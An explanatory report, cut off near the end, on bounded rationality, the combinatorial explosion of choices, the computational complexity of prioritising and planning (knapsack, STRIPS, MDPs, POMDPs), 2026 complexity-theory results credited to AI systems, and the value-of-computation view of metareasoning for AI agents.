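# Bounded rationality and the combinatorial explosion of choices: how finite computation limits the way AI agents set priorities and plan

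## What bounded rationality means and how choices multiply

Bounded rationality is rational choice by an agent with limited information, time and computing power. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who also helped found artificial intelligence research, introduced the term in the 1950s to correct economic models in which people know every option and always pick the best. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists adopted the idea because it applies to more than people. A firm planning its production, a chess program and an AI system working alone on software all have more possible courses of action than they can examine. Much of this difficulty comes from the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible choices multiplies as a problem gains items, steps or outcomes.

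### The ideal and Simon's objection

The standard account of ideal choice is expected-utility maximisation. The agent lists its options. For each option it lists the possible outcomes, gives each outcome a probability and a utility (a number for how much the agent values it), multiplies the two and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the highest total. In symbols, an option P with outcomes x₁, x₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, … has the value

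V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

In a small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, one gamble offers even chances of losing €10 and winning €20, and another has the same stakes but a two-thirds chance of losing. If utility is just money, the first gamble is worth €5 on average and the second nothing, so an agent takes the first.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this rule a formal justification in the 1940s. They proved that any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as though maximising such a sum. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles without cycles in its rankings, must not treat one outcome as infinitely better than another, and must not reverse a ranking when the same third gamble is mixed equally into both sides. The theorem describes which patterns of choice are consistent but not how an agent could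 work those choices out, which is where Simon's objection starts.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon stated the classical rule in much the form above and asked what an agent would need in order to follow it. The agent would have to know every outcome that could follow from each option, put a value on each outcome, rank them all consistently, and assign each a definite probability. Simon found no evidence that people perform these computations in situations of any complexity, though he allowed that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious. He proposed a theory based on the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. In a second paper, in 1956, he argued that real environments have features that let quite simple mechanisms of choice do well enough.

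Simon treated limits on computation as part of the problem an agent faces, even though they lie "within the skin" of the organism. He did not consider an agent irrational because of these limits, just as nobody calls an animal irrational for failing to run faster than its top speed. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) noted that Gary Becker counted any departure from utility maximisation as irrational, including the behaviour Simon called boundedly rational. Simon's alternative to maximisation, satisficing, means taking the first option that meets a set standard; a later section examines it.

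### Information, computation and time

The lecture also listed three ways real agents fall short of omniscience: they do not know all the alternatives, they are uncertain about outside events, and they cannot calculate the consequences. The first two are shortages of information, and the third is a shortage of computation. Time is a further limit, and it is useful to treat it separately because relieving one shortage may not relieve another.

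Simon's early fieldwork includes a clear case of decision-makers lacking information. In 1934–35 he studied the public playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The two managers agreed on the aims of the programme but quarrelled constantly over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. One saw a playground as a patch of green in a gray city, the other as a place where children could play together under adult guidance. The textbook economic solution was to shift money until the last dollar spent on either brought the same return. Simon concluded that the managers could not do this because nobody had any measure of what a dollar of either produced. Faster calculation would not have helped, because they lacked the figures to calculate with.

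An agent can have complete information and still lack the computation to use it fully. A chess player can see the whole board and know all the rules, but no player can trace every consequence of every move. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a purer example in 1967, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which someone must bet on a remote digit of π. The definition of π determines the digit, and expected-utility theory assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. To comply with the theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could be amended to account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to a paradox but could not prove it.

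Time matters because the world changes while the agent thinks. Tom Griffiths, who studies human and machine cognition at Princeton, wrote in an essay for Edge that deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. More computing power often helps an agent meet a deadline, but not always. Extra machines can't share the work of a calculation if each step needs the result of the one before, and some information isn't available until events produce it.

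### Counting the options

Suppose an organisation has thirty candidate projects and may take on any combination of them. Each project is either in or out, so there are 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, possible selections. Choices also multiply when tasks must be put in order. Ten tasks can be done in 3,628,800 different orders, because there are ten choices for the first place, nine for the second and so on.

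The number of possible multi-step plans grows with the branching factor, which is how many options are open at each step. With three actions available at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, fixed sequences of actions.

A computer that checks a million sets of projects a second would get through all billion in about eighteen minutes. With sixty projects instead of thirty, it would need more than 36,000 years. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more projects in the same time, because adding ten projects multiplies the number of sets by 1,024.

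Uncertainty greatly increases the number of possible plans. Suppose the agent still has three actions and ten steps, but each action can have two outcomes, such as success or failure. A fixed sequence of actions is now a poor plan, since the agent would want to do something different after a failure. It needs a contingent plan, also called a policy, which specifies what to do after each possible observation. Such a plan has one decision point at the first step, two at the second, four at the third, and so on up to 512 at the tenth, for a total of 1,023. The agent can choose any of the three actions at each point, so there are 3¹⁰²³ different plans, or about 10⁴⁸⁸, compared with an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

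Simon similarly estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, a branching factor of a little over thirty. He then tried a selective procedure on two positions. He looked for a clearly won position that seemed within reach, picked a move that might lead there, and checked the opponent's replies. The procedure cut the lines of play he had to examine to fewer than a hundred. This rough experiment does not show that those lines always include the best move, but it does show that the number of legal continuations may be a poor measure of the work a competent player has to do.

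### When a huge count is easy

Sometimes the structure of a problem removes nearly all the work without making the result worse. If the value of each of the thirty projects does not depend on the others, and there is money for all of them, the organisation can find the best of the billion selections by making thirty separate yes-or-no decisions.

Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, is the corresponding method for plans over time. Simon applied it to selling a house in the appendix to his 1955 paper. In a simplified version with invented figures, a seller receives one offer a day for three days, equally likely to be $100,000, $200,000 or $300,000, and must take the third day's offer if the house is still unsold.

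- On day three the seller can expect $200,000 on average.
- On day two, waiting is therefore worth $200,000. The seller should refuse $100,000, accept $300,000, and may do either with $200,000. The average result is about $233,000.
- On day one, waiting is worth $233,000, so only the top offer is good enough.

Simon derived the general rule that each day's lowest acceptable price equals what the seller can expect from holding out and choosing well afterwards. For a hundred days, the seller would need a hundred such calculations and would never have to list the possible histories of offers.

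The same method avoids checking all 10⁴⁸⁸ plans if a short summary captures everything about the past that matters for the future. Computer scientists call such a summary a state. Suppose there are five states. For the tenth step, the agent compares the three actions in each state and records the best action and its value. It then does the same for the ninth step, using the values it just recorded, and works back to the first step. This takes 5 × 3 × 10 = 150 evaluations, and the result is as good as the best contingent plan.

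Dynamic programming depends on the number of states being small. A situation that takes thirty independent yes-or-no facts to describe has 2³⁰ states, so the combinatorial explosion returns in the table the agent has to fill in. Simon encountered this problem in factory scheduling, where he said that dynamic programming often poses "intolerable computational burdens". He and his colleagues avoided it by assuming that all the costs were quadratic, which made the best rule easy to compute. The rule was optimal for the simplified factory and might be satisfactory for the real one. An agent can also lack the information it needs. The house seller in Simon's model has to know the odds of every future offer, which few sellers do.

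### What "hard" means in complexity theory

Counting a problem's options does not show how hard it is, so computer scientists measure how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger, using the best possible method. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. These problems count as efficiently solvable.

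NP is the class of problems where a yes answer comes with evidence that a program can check quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Tens of thousands of known problems are linked so that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all the others. Whether P and NP are the same class was still an open question in December 2026.

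AI has recently helped show that one hard problem can be solved faster than expected, but this doesn't settle that question. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve 3SAT, the NP-hard problem of satisfying a long list of simple logical conditions. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√(log n)) for n variables. This is less time than the conjecture allowed, but it still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

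PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory (again, a fixed power of the input length), however long it runs. It includes everything in NP, because a program can test candidate solutions one at a time and reuse the same memory. Typical PSPACE problems have the form of a game, where the task is to decide whether there is a move such that, for every reply, a further move leads to a win. Contingent planning has this form too, with the world's possible outcomes in place of the opponent's replies. A full contingent plan can also be too long to write out. Thirty steps with two outcomes each give over a billion decision points, so even checking a proposed plan may not be quick.

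All these labels describe the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard and P differs from NP, no method solves every instance quickly, but many instances may still be easy, and researchers can sometimes solve a very large one with enough effort. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, an instance of the NP-hard travelling-salesman problem. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be even 0.01 percent shorter. They needed another eleven months, until May 2004, to prove that his route was the shortest, and this work did not change the route. The full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

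### Language-model agents and their limits

Most current AI agents are built around a language model, a program trained to predict text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of one. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes the bare model as stateless, meaning that it turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing afterwards. An agent runs the model in a loop. The model reads a goal and the latest observations, then writes an action, such as running a program or searching the web. Surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

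The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. On a long task, the agent has to drop, summarise or file away whatever no longer fits. Reasoning tokens are the text the model writes to itself before it answers or acts, and their number is the main measure of how long it thinks. Each token takes computing power and a little time.

According to Foster, these agents, unlike earlier planning software, don't need to be given a list of possible behaviours or a model of the task in advance. They make up a course of action as they go, within the limits of their tools, permissions and computing power. That leaves them with an enormous number of options. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible strings of ten tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, and training steers the model away from them, much as experience steers a chess player away from most legal moves.

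Every agent is bounded, even a very large AI system, but the bounds may not make much difference. A system that has learned which few options are worth considering might plan almost as well as an unlimited one on most tasks people care about, or it might do so only until tasks become too long, unfamiliar or uncertain. The rest of this report is about whether the bounds on large AI systems matter in practice, and for which tasks.

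## The case that finite computation limits every agent

The strongest argument that finite computation limits large machines as well as human brains places the limit in the planning problems themselves. It relies on reductions, which are quick procedures for rewriting one problem as another, so that a fast method for the second also gives a fast method for the first. If some agent could always find the best plan quickly, anyone could rewrite a notoriously hard problem as a planning question, give it to the agent and read the solution off the plan.

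The argument does not depend on how the agent thinks. In *Tractable Choice*, a 2023 essay for economists and computer scientists, Camara uses it to answer the objection that people are not computers. If no efficient program could match a person's choices, that person could be used to solve problems that science and industry have failed to solve for decades, and nobody has found such a person.

### Priorities as a knapsack

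An agent has ten hours and three possible tasks. One takes six hours and is worth 66 points. The other two take five hours each and are worth 50 points each. If the agent ranks tasks by value per hour, the six-hour task comes first, at 11 points an hour against 10. Doing it leaves four hours, too few for either of the others, so the agent finishes with 66 points. Doing the other two tasks would have earned 100.

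Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem. Task i has value vᵢ and takes tᵢ hours, the agent has T hours, and each xᵢ is 1 if the agent does the task and 0 if not:

maximise v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … while keeping t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + … ≤ T

The problem is NP-hard because tasks are all-or-nothing. If an agent could do two-thirds of a task for two-thirds of its value, ranking tasks by value per hour would always be optimal.

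This problem is easier to approximate than many NP-hard problems, though. The ranking rule's total falls short of the best total by at most the value of the first task that doesn't fit. If no task takes more than 1 percent of the available time, the shortfall is at most 1 percent of the best total.

For bigger tasks, the agent can round every value down to a coarse unit and then tabulate the least time needed to reach each possible total value. With thirty tasks and a tolerance of 1 percent, the unit can be 1/3,000 of the most valuable task's value. No total then exceeds 90,000 units, so the table has about 2.7 million entries, compared with about a billion possible selections of tasks. With a thousand tasks, the table has about 100 billion entries, which an ordinary computer can fill in minutes, while the number of possible selections has 302 digits. An agent whose goals don't affect one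 another can therefore set near-optimal priorities with little computation.

### Goals that help or hinder each other

Most real goals affect one another. Learning a language makes a posting abroad more valuable, and two projects may need the same engineer in the same week. Thirty goals form 435 pairs, any of which may matter.

Suppose an agent has room for a fixed number of tasks, each needing the same amount of resources, and the value of a selection is the number of pairs in it that help each other. Finding the best selection is at least as hard as finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. The rounding method doesn't work here because it relies on adding up the value of each task separately.

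Settling for a good approximation doesn't help in general either. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem by Pasin Manurangsi about this problem. For long enough lists of projects, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best total, however small. This holds even when a perfect selection exists in which every pair helps. The theorem assumes the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that became important in 2026. Conflicts between projects cause similar trouble, because looking for projects that never clash is the same kind of search with "doesn't clash" in place of "helps".

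Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, studied which preferences escape the difficulty. The agent in the paper makes many decisions at once, such as an investor choosing among assets. Each decision is a choice between lotteries. The agent can combine its choices freely, with no budget linking them, so any difficulty must come from its preferences.

Camara's first theorem covers symmetric preferences, where it makes no difference which decision produced which amount, as with income from several sources. If P differs from NP, maximising expected utility is tractable only when the utility function is additively separable:

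u(x₁, x₂, …) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + …

An agent with an additively separable utility function can make each decision without considering the others, which is called narrow choice bracketing. But for an investor who cares only about total income, additive separability requires risk neutrality, meaning that an extra $1,000 counts the same in good years and bad. If the investor is at all risk-averse, exact maximisation is intractable.

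One of Camara's examples shows where the hardness comes from. Someone can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. For each kind of fruit, they choose between a ticket that pays out if a coin lands heads and one that pays out if the same coin lands tails. With two kinds of fruit, the best choice is heads for one and tails for the other, which guarantees something to eat. A person who brackets narrowly, considering each fruit separately, sees the two tickets as equally good and may pick heads twice, going hungry half the time.

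If the coin is replaced with a hundred equally likely events, and each ticket pays out in some of them, the best combination of tickets covers as many events as possible. An event can stand for a logical condition such as "A or not B", and the choice of ticket can stand for making A true or false. The agent then has to satisfy as many conditions as it can, which is an NP-hard problem.

Camara also had a theorem for preferences that aren't symmetric, which allows limited interaction between choices. For example, a shopper might work out whether to buy sunscreen or a winter coat for each place they could live, and then choose where to live. The part of that theorem showing that denser interactions are intractable assumed a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026, so it needs a new proof from a weaker assumption. The theorem about symmetric preferences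 assumes only that P differs from NP.

An agent that can't find the best combination might aim for a guaranteed fraction of it, and here Camara found a trilemma. For many objectives, a way of choosing can have any two of three properties but not all three:

- an efficient program can carry it out;
- it guarantees some fixed fraction of the best payoff;
- it is consistent with maximising some expected utility.

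Some efficient methods guarantee at least half of the best payoff, but their choices violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions. An efficient agent that meets those conditions cannot guarantee any fraction of the best payoff. The trilemma rests on an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, it holds even if the agent has unlimited preparation before it sees its options, as long as what it brings to the decision is of modest size. Long training would therefore not avoid the trilemma.

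These theorems apply to procedures that must handle every possible menu of options. They don't limit any single decision because, as Camara points out, a program can memorise the best answer to one menu. They also don't rule out a method that finds the best option in a minute 99 percent of the time and otherwise picks a worse one. Camara accepts that such a method may be reasonable, but it isn't expected-utility maximisation, which requires choosing the best option every time.

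### Working out what the evidence means

In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026), the Yale economist Yi Liu found that even a single decision between two actions can be intractable if the agent has to interpret evidence first. The agent in Liu's model knows exactly how the evidence came about but still has to calculate what it implies.

Suppose, with invented payoffs, that a regulator must approve or reject a drug. Approving is worth 10 if the drug is safe and 2 if it isn't. Rejecting is worth 5 if the drug is safe and 10 if it isn't. A regulator who always rejects, whatever the evidence, is guaranteed at least half of the best possible payoff. Liu proved that if P differs from NP, no efficient deterministic rule can guarantee 51 percent after every possible test result, even if the test has only two possible results.

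The proof builds a test whose result reveals the truth only if some long logical formula has a solution, so interpreting the result means solving the formula. Few real drug trials have this structure, so the theorem is best read as a limit on guarantees rather than a description of typical evidence. Liu also found that the difficulty goes away if the range of possible results is limited and the agent can tolerate occasional failures, because the agent can then simulate the test many times and count the outcomes.

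### How hard planning is

In classical planning, the simplest kind, the agent can see everything, nothing happens by chance, and nobody else acts. A situation is a list of yes-or-no facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which change some of the facts.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. This holds even when every action has only two preconditions and two effects.

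Planning is hard partly because a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where a player moves discs one at a time between three pegs, the shortest solution with thirty discs takes over a billion moves. A planner can check whether a plan exists without writing it down. It guesses a situation halfway through the plan, checks whether the first half is possible, and then reuses the same memory to check the second half, splitting each half in the same way. A billion-step plan needs only about thirty levels of halving, so the memory stays small. But the planner may have to try every possible situation as the midpoint at every level, which takes an enormous amount of time.

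The reduction in the other direction turns each step of a computer program into an action. A planner that was fast on every problem could therefore quickly predict the outcome of any program that uses a modest amount of memory.

Bylander also looked for restrictions that make planning easier. If actions can only make facts true, the shortest plan has no more steps than there are facts, and the problem drops to NP-complete (in NP, and as hard as anything there). If each action changes a single fact and never requires another fact to be false, the problem can be solved efficiently. A version of the block-stacking puzzle meets these conditions, and the agent can always solve it by taking every stack apart and rebuilding from the table up.

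Finding the shortest plan can be hard even when finding some plan is trivial. If every action is always available and makes up to three facts true, any reachable goal is easy to reach, but finding the fewest actions that reach it is NP-complete. These results hold however the planner works. Bylander concluded that they were "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", which aims to work on any subject.

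When actions have uncertain effects but the agent can always see the current situation, the standard model is a Markov decision process. If the description lists every state separately, dynamic programming finds the best policy efficiently. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that even this easy case is among the hardest problems in P, so running many processors in parallel most likely can't make it dramatically faster.

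However, nobody lists the states of a realistic problem one by one. A planner describes the world by its facts, and the combinatorial explosion returns because each added fact can multiply the number of states. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) state in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* that, with very compact descriptions, provably no polynomial-time method can find the best policy. When the plan has no short deadline, the work in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of facts. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, because mathematicians showed in the 1960s that programs can solve some problems in exponential time that they can't solve in polynomial time.

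Planning is even harder when some facts are hidden. A doctor sees test results but not the disease itself, so the best next step can depend on everything that has happened so far. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with hidden facts over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when the problem description lists every state.

Sticking to simple policies doesn't avoid the problem. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, even calculating how well a given small policy would do on average is complete for PP, the class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of the possible outcomes of a random process are successes. PP contains all of NP. Finding the best small policy is harder still. Planning is harder again when several agents must cooperate and each sees only its own part of the situation, and it is then provably intractable even over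 a fairly short period.

When some facts are hidden from an agent and the number of steps is unlimited, no program can correctly decide in every case whether a good enough policy exists, however much time and memory it has. Rintanen (2001), in *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, credits Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon with proving in 1999 that this question is undecidable.

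This result is less severe for an agent that cares less about the distant future. If each step's reward counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, everything after the first 44 steps makes up less than 1 percent of the total possible reward, so the agent can ignore it with little loss. But it must still plan over a fixed number of steps, which is PSPACE-complete.

| Planning problem | Worst-case difficulty | Unproved assumption needed |
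|---|---|---|
| Certain effects, everything visible | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Chance, everything visible, states listed one by one | Efficient | None |
| Chance, everything visible, compact description, no short deadline | Exponential time | None |
| Chance and hidden facts, fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Chance and hidden facts, no limit on steps | Undecidable | None |

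P ≠ PSPACE is also unproved, but it is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP. Because PSPACE contains NP, P ≠ NP would imply P ≠ PSPACE, but P might still differ from PSPACE even if P = NP. The intractability of the knapsack problem and Camara's theorem on symmetric preferences both depend on P ≠ NP.

### What faster machines buy

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. For a program that examines every line of play, each further step multiplies the work by 35. The number of extra steps that a million times more computing buys is therefore

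log(1,000,000) / log(35) ≈ 3.9

A program that could look ten steps ahead could now look not quite fourteen. Quantum computers would help more, but they would not remove the limit. The best quantum method for unstructured search needs roughly the square root of the number of tries that a classical search needs, so it could at most double the depth.

Physics also limits how much any computer can compute. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If examining each line of play erases even one bit, the Sun's entire output for a year would power a search of about 35 steps with 35 options at each step. A computer that never erased anything could in theory avoid this limit. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the whole observable universe can have performed at most about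 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since it began. That many operations would cover a search of fewer than 78 such steps, or a check of every possible selection from a list of about 400 projects.

These figures apply only to exhaustive search, which strong chess players avoid. The argument therefore also needs the hardness theorems, which cover every method, including ones nobody has thought of yet. If P differs from NP, the time needed to solve an NP-hard problem must grow faster than any fixed power of its size, but it might still grow much more slowly than the time needed to try everything. For about 25 years, most researchers addressed this uncertainty by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

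### What AI systems changed in 2026

The hypothesis stated that the time needed to solve 3SAT must multiply by at least some fixed factor with each added variable. Anthropic published its own refutation in the same month as OpenAI, also with an algorithm found by an AI model. Brunner and colleagues, who belong to a group at MIT that studies hard problems, give the running time of both algorithms more exactly, for n variables, as

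2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks very slowly. Even if the constant factor hidden by the O were 1, the fraction would equal 1 at 65,536 variables, so the formula would not guarantee any gain over trying every assignment. The fraction would fall to one half only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

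The real constants are much worse. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be before the new algorithms beat the best older ones. For counting solutions to formulas with as many conditions as variables, the crossover for Anthropic's published algorithm is at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions, which Majdoddin's improvements lower to about 2⁴²⁰, or 10¹²⁶. For general formulas, the improved estimate is that the number of variables must reach 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. OpenAI's main algorithm amounts to exhaustive search until the number of variables reaches about 2 to the power of 10.9 billion.

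Majdoddin proved that no algorithm in a broad class built like Anthropic's offers an advantage on general formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a usable version would need a new idea, not just refinements.

Researchers disagree about where this may lead. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, told AFP (2026) that the result could make much more efficient computing possible in many areas. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone but thought later improvements might matter. Better results often follow a first breakthrough, and in 2026 AI systems have made this happen quickly. On the evidence so far, these algorithms don't help any agent plan better.

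Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to prove hundreds of theorems showing that other problems are hard. Brunner and colleagues propose basing these theorems on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can decide whether logical formulas of length L are satisfiable in time 2^(L^0.99), or with any other fixed power below 1 in place of 0.99. The new algorithms don't disprove it, because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of L.

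Brunner and colleagues show that most of the old results survive with slightly smaller exponents. For example, the old hypothesis implied that the time needed to find the shortest round trip through n points on a map must grow at least roughly like 2 to the power of n^0.5. The new one still rules out 2 to the power of n^0.49, which is hardly different for a planner. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproved, but they have already listed weaker conjectures to fall back on if it fails.

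Some of the same results also follow from a different assumption. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, starts from the problem of finding k mutually connected points in a network of n points, which is like choosing k goals from a list of n so that every pair is compatible. For ten goals out of a thousand, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ candidate sets. The assumption in Molter's title is that no algorithm can solve this problem in a time that grows as the same fixed power of n for every k. This assumption could still hold if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were refuted, and Molter used it to recover lower bounds for a range of network problems.

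In early October of the same autumn, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, showing that good approximations are hard to find for some problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, gives a precise version of the conjecture. Given a large set of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknowns in clock-style arithmetic, finding an assignment that satisfies just 1 percent of them is NP-hard, even if some assignment satisfies 99 percent.

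Khot's conjecture matters for planning because it implies exact limits on how well efficient methods can approximate many other problems. One such problem is dividing a group into two teams so as to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Since the 1990s computer scientists have had an efficient method that always separates at least 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best possible division. It is now NP-hard to guarantee anything better. For an agent, 87.8 percent may be enough, so a limit on approximation is not always a serious handicap. But for choosing projects that help each other, Manurangsi's theorem rules out an efficient method that guarantees any fixed percentage of the best result.

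Some long-standing beliefs about how fast problems can be solved were also wrong, though by small margins. Aaronson reports that Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, using the crucial idea from an Anthropic model, found a way to compute the shortest routes between all pairs of n places in about n^2.9995 steps. Experts had believed for half a century that the exponent could not be lower than 3. For a million places, the smaller exponent saves less than 1 percent of the work, even before counting overhead.

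On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs of another conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant posed this algebraic relative of P ≠ NP in 1979. According to the Czech technology site Root.cz, both companies also supplied proofs that a computer can check.

The standard example compares the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant subtracts some of the terms that the permanent adds. Additions and multiplications are enough to compute the determinant efficiently, but the proofs establish that they aren't enough to do so for the permanent in general. If the table records which workers can do which jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a suitable job of their own. Counting these ways is therefore intractable for any method that uses only arithmetic.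 The result doesn't cover programs that also manipulate the individual bits of the numbers, which is one reason it doesn't prove that P differs from NP.

### If P turned out to equal NP

Eurasia Review noted on 3 December 2026 that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed P versus NP as unsolved, with a million-dollar prize for settling it. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88 percent of theoretical computer scientists believed that P and NP differ. According to Root.cz, Aaronson felt for the first time after the November results that proving this might not be far off. A poll of experts is weaker evidence than before 2026, since most of the field also trusted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But the new algorithms only reduce the exponent, and P = NP would require removing exponential growth altogether.

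A proof that P equals NP might not help a planner because, as Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) points out, it need not provide a shortcut that is fast enough in practice. An algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would count as efficient, but it would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of length ten.

If a proof that P = NP came with a fast algorithm, agents could solve knapsack problems exactly, choose the best set of interacting projects and find the shortest delivery routes. They still could not efficiently solve every planning problem that involves chance and has a compact description, because such problems provably take exponential time in the worst case, whether or not P = NP. Planning with hidden facts and no limit on the number of steps would remain undecidable.

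## The view that a bounded agent should optimise its use of thought

An agent that can't examine all its options has to choose which ones to examine. Many researchers in AI and psychology treat this choice like any other decision. On their view, thinking is an action that takes time or money and may lead to a better choice, so an agent should keep thinking only while the expected improvement is worth more than the time or money required. For a language-model agent, writing another thousand reasoning tokens is such an action.

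The view grew out of work on the value of information. According to *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020), Ronald Howard was the first to calculate what a piece of information is worth to a decision-maker. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the next step to 1968, when J. E. Matheson applied Howard's idea to computations and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search. Good later gave the name "type II rationality" to maximising expected utility while taking into account the resources that deliberation uses. In the 1980s Eric Horvitz used decision theory to design ideal agents with bounded resources, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied it to a program that played Othello. These researchers use the term "metareasoning" for reasoning about what to think about and when to stop.

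### The value of a computation

Suppose an agent must choose between two projects. Project A is worth 10 for certain. Project B is worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances, and an hour of study would reveal which. Without studying, the agent takes A, because B is worth only 8 on average. If it studies first, it takes B when B turns out to be worth 16 and A otherwise, so it can expect

½ × 16 + ½ × 10 = 13

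Studying raises the expected result from 10 to 13, so it pays if the hour costs less than 3.

Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, gives a current version of the general rule. If mₐ is the expected value of option a on what the agent knows, the value of a computation c, assuming that the agent acts straight afterwards, is

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ mₐ(after c)] − maxₐ mₐ(now) − cost(c)

Studying B is useful only because it might change the agent's choice. If A were worth 17, studying B would gain the agent nothing, however uncertain B's value was.

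A computation can therefore be very informative and nearly useless. Suppose an agent has to guess two unknown facts. The first is the result of a fair coin toss, and a wrong guess costs $1. The second has a 10 percent chance of being true, and a wrong guess costs $100. Learning the result of the toss yields one bit of information and saves 50 cents on average. Learning the second fact yields less than half a bit but saves $10 on average. Tuisov used an example of this form to prove that an agent that always seeks the most information can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. But if the possible loss is limited and depends only on the facts in question, a computation that reveals very little about them can't be worth much.

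An agent also cannot rank its open questions once and for all, because the value of answering one can depend on what other options the agent has. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances in each case. The agent can look up either value, but each lookup subtracts 0.2 from its result. With only these two options, looking up the first raises the expected result from 1 to 1.25, before the deduction. Looking up the second does not raise it, because even the second option's lower value beats the first option's average of zero. But if the agent also has a third option worth exactly 1, looking up the second option raises the expected result to 1.375, and it becomes the better question to ask.

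Hay and colleagues also proved that an ideal agent performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In the project example, perfect information is worth 3, so at a cost of 0.1 per computation the average can't exceed 30.

On a particular occasion, though, there may be no limit to how much an ideal agent computes. Suppose an agent knows that an action succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time, and simulates it to find out which. After equal numbers of successes and failures, the agent knows only what it knew at the start. If simulating was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile again, because the agent can't recover the computation it has already used. This can happen repeatedly, so an ideal agent will occasionally use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth.

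### Four standards of rationality

In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compared four standards that a designer might hold an agent to.

- Perfect rationality means always taking the action with the highest expected utility, given what the agent has observed, at the moment the action is due. Thinking takes no time.
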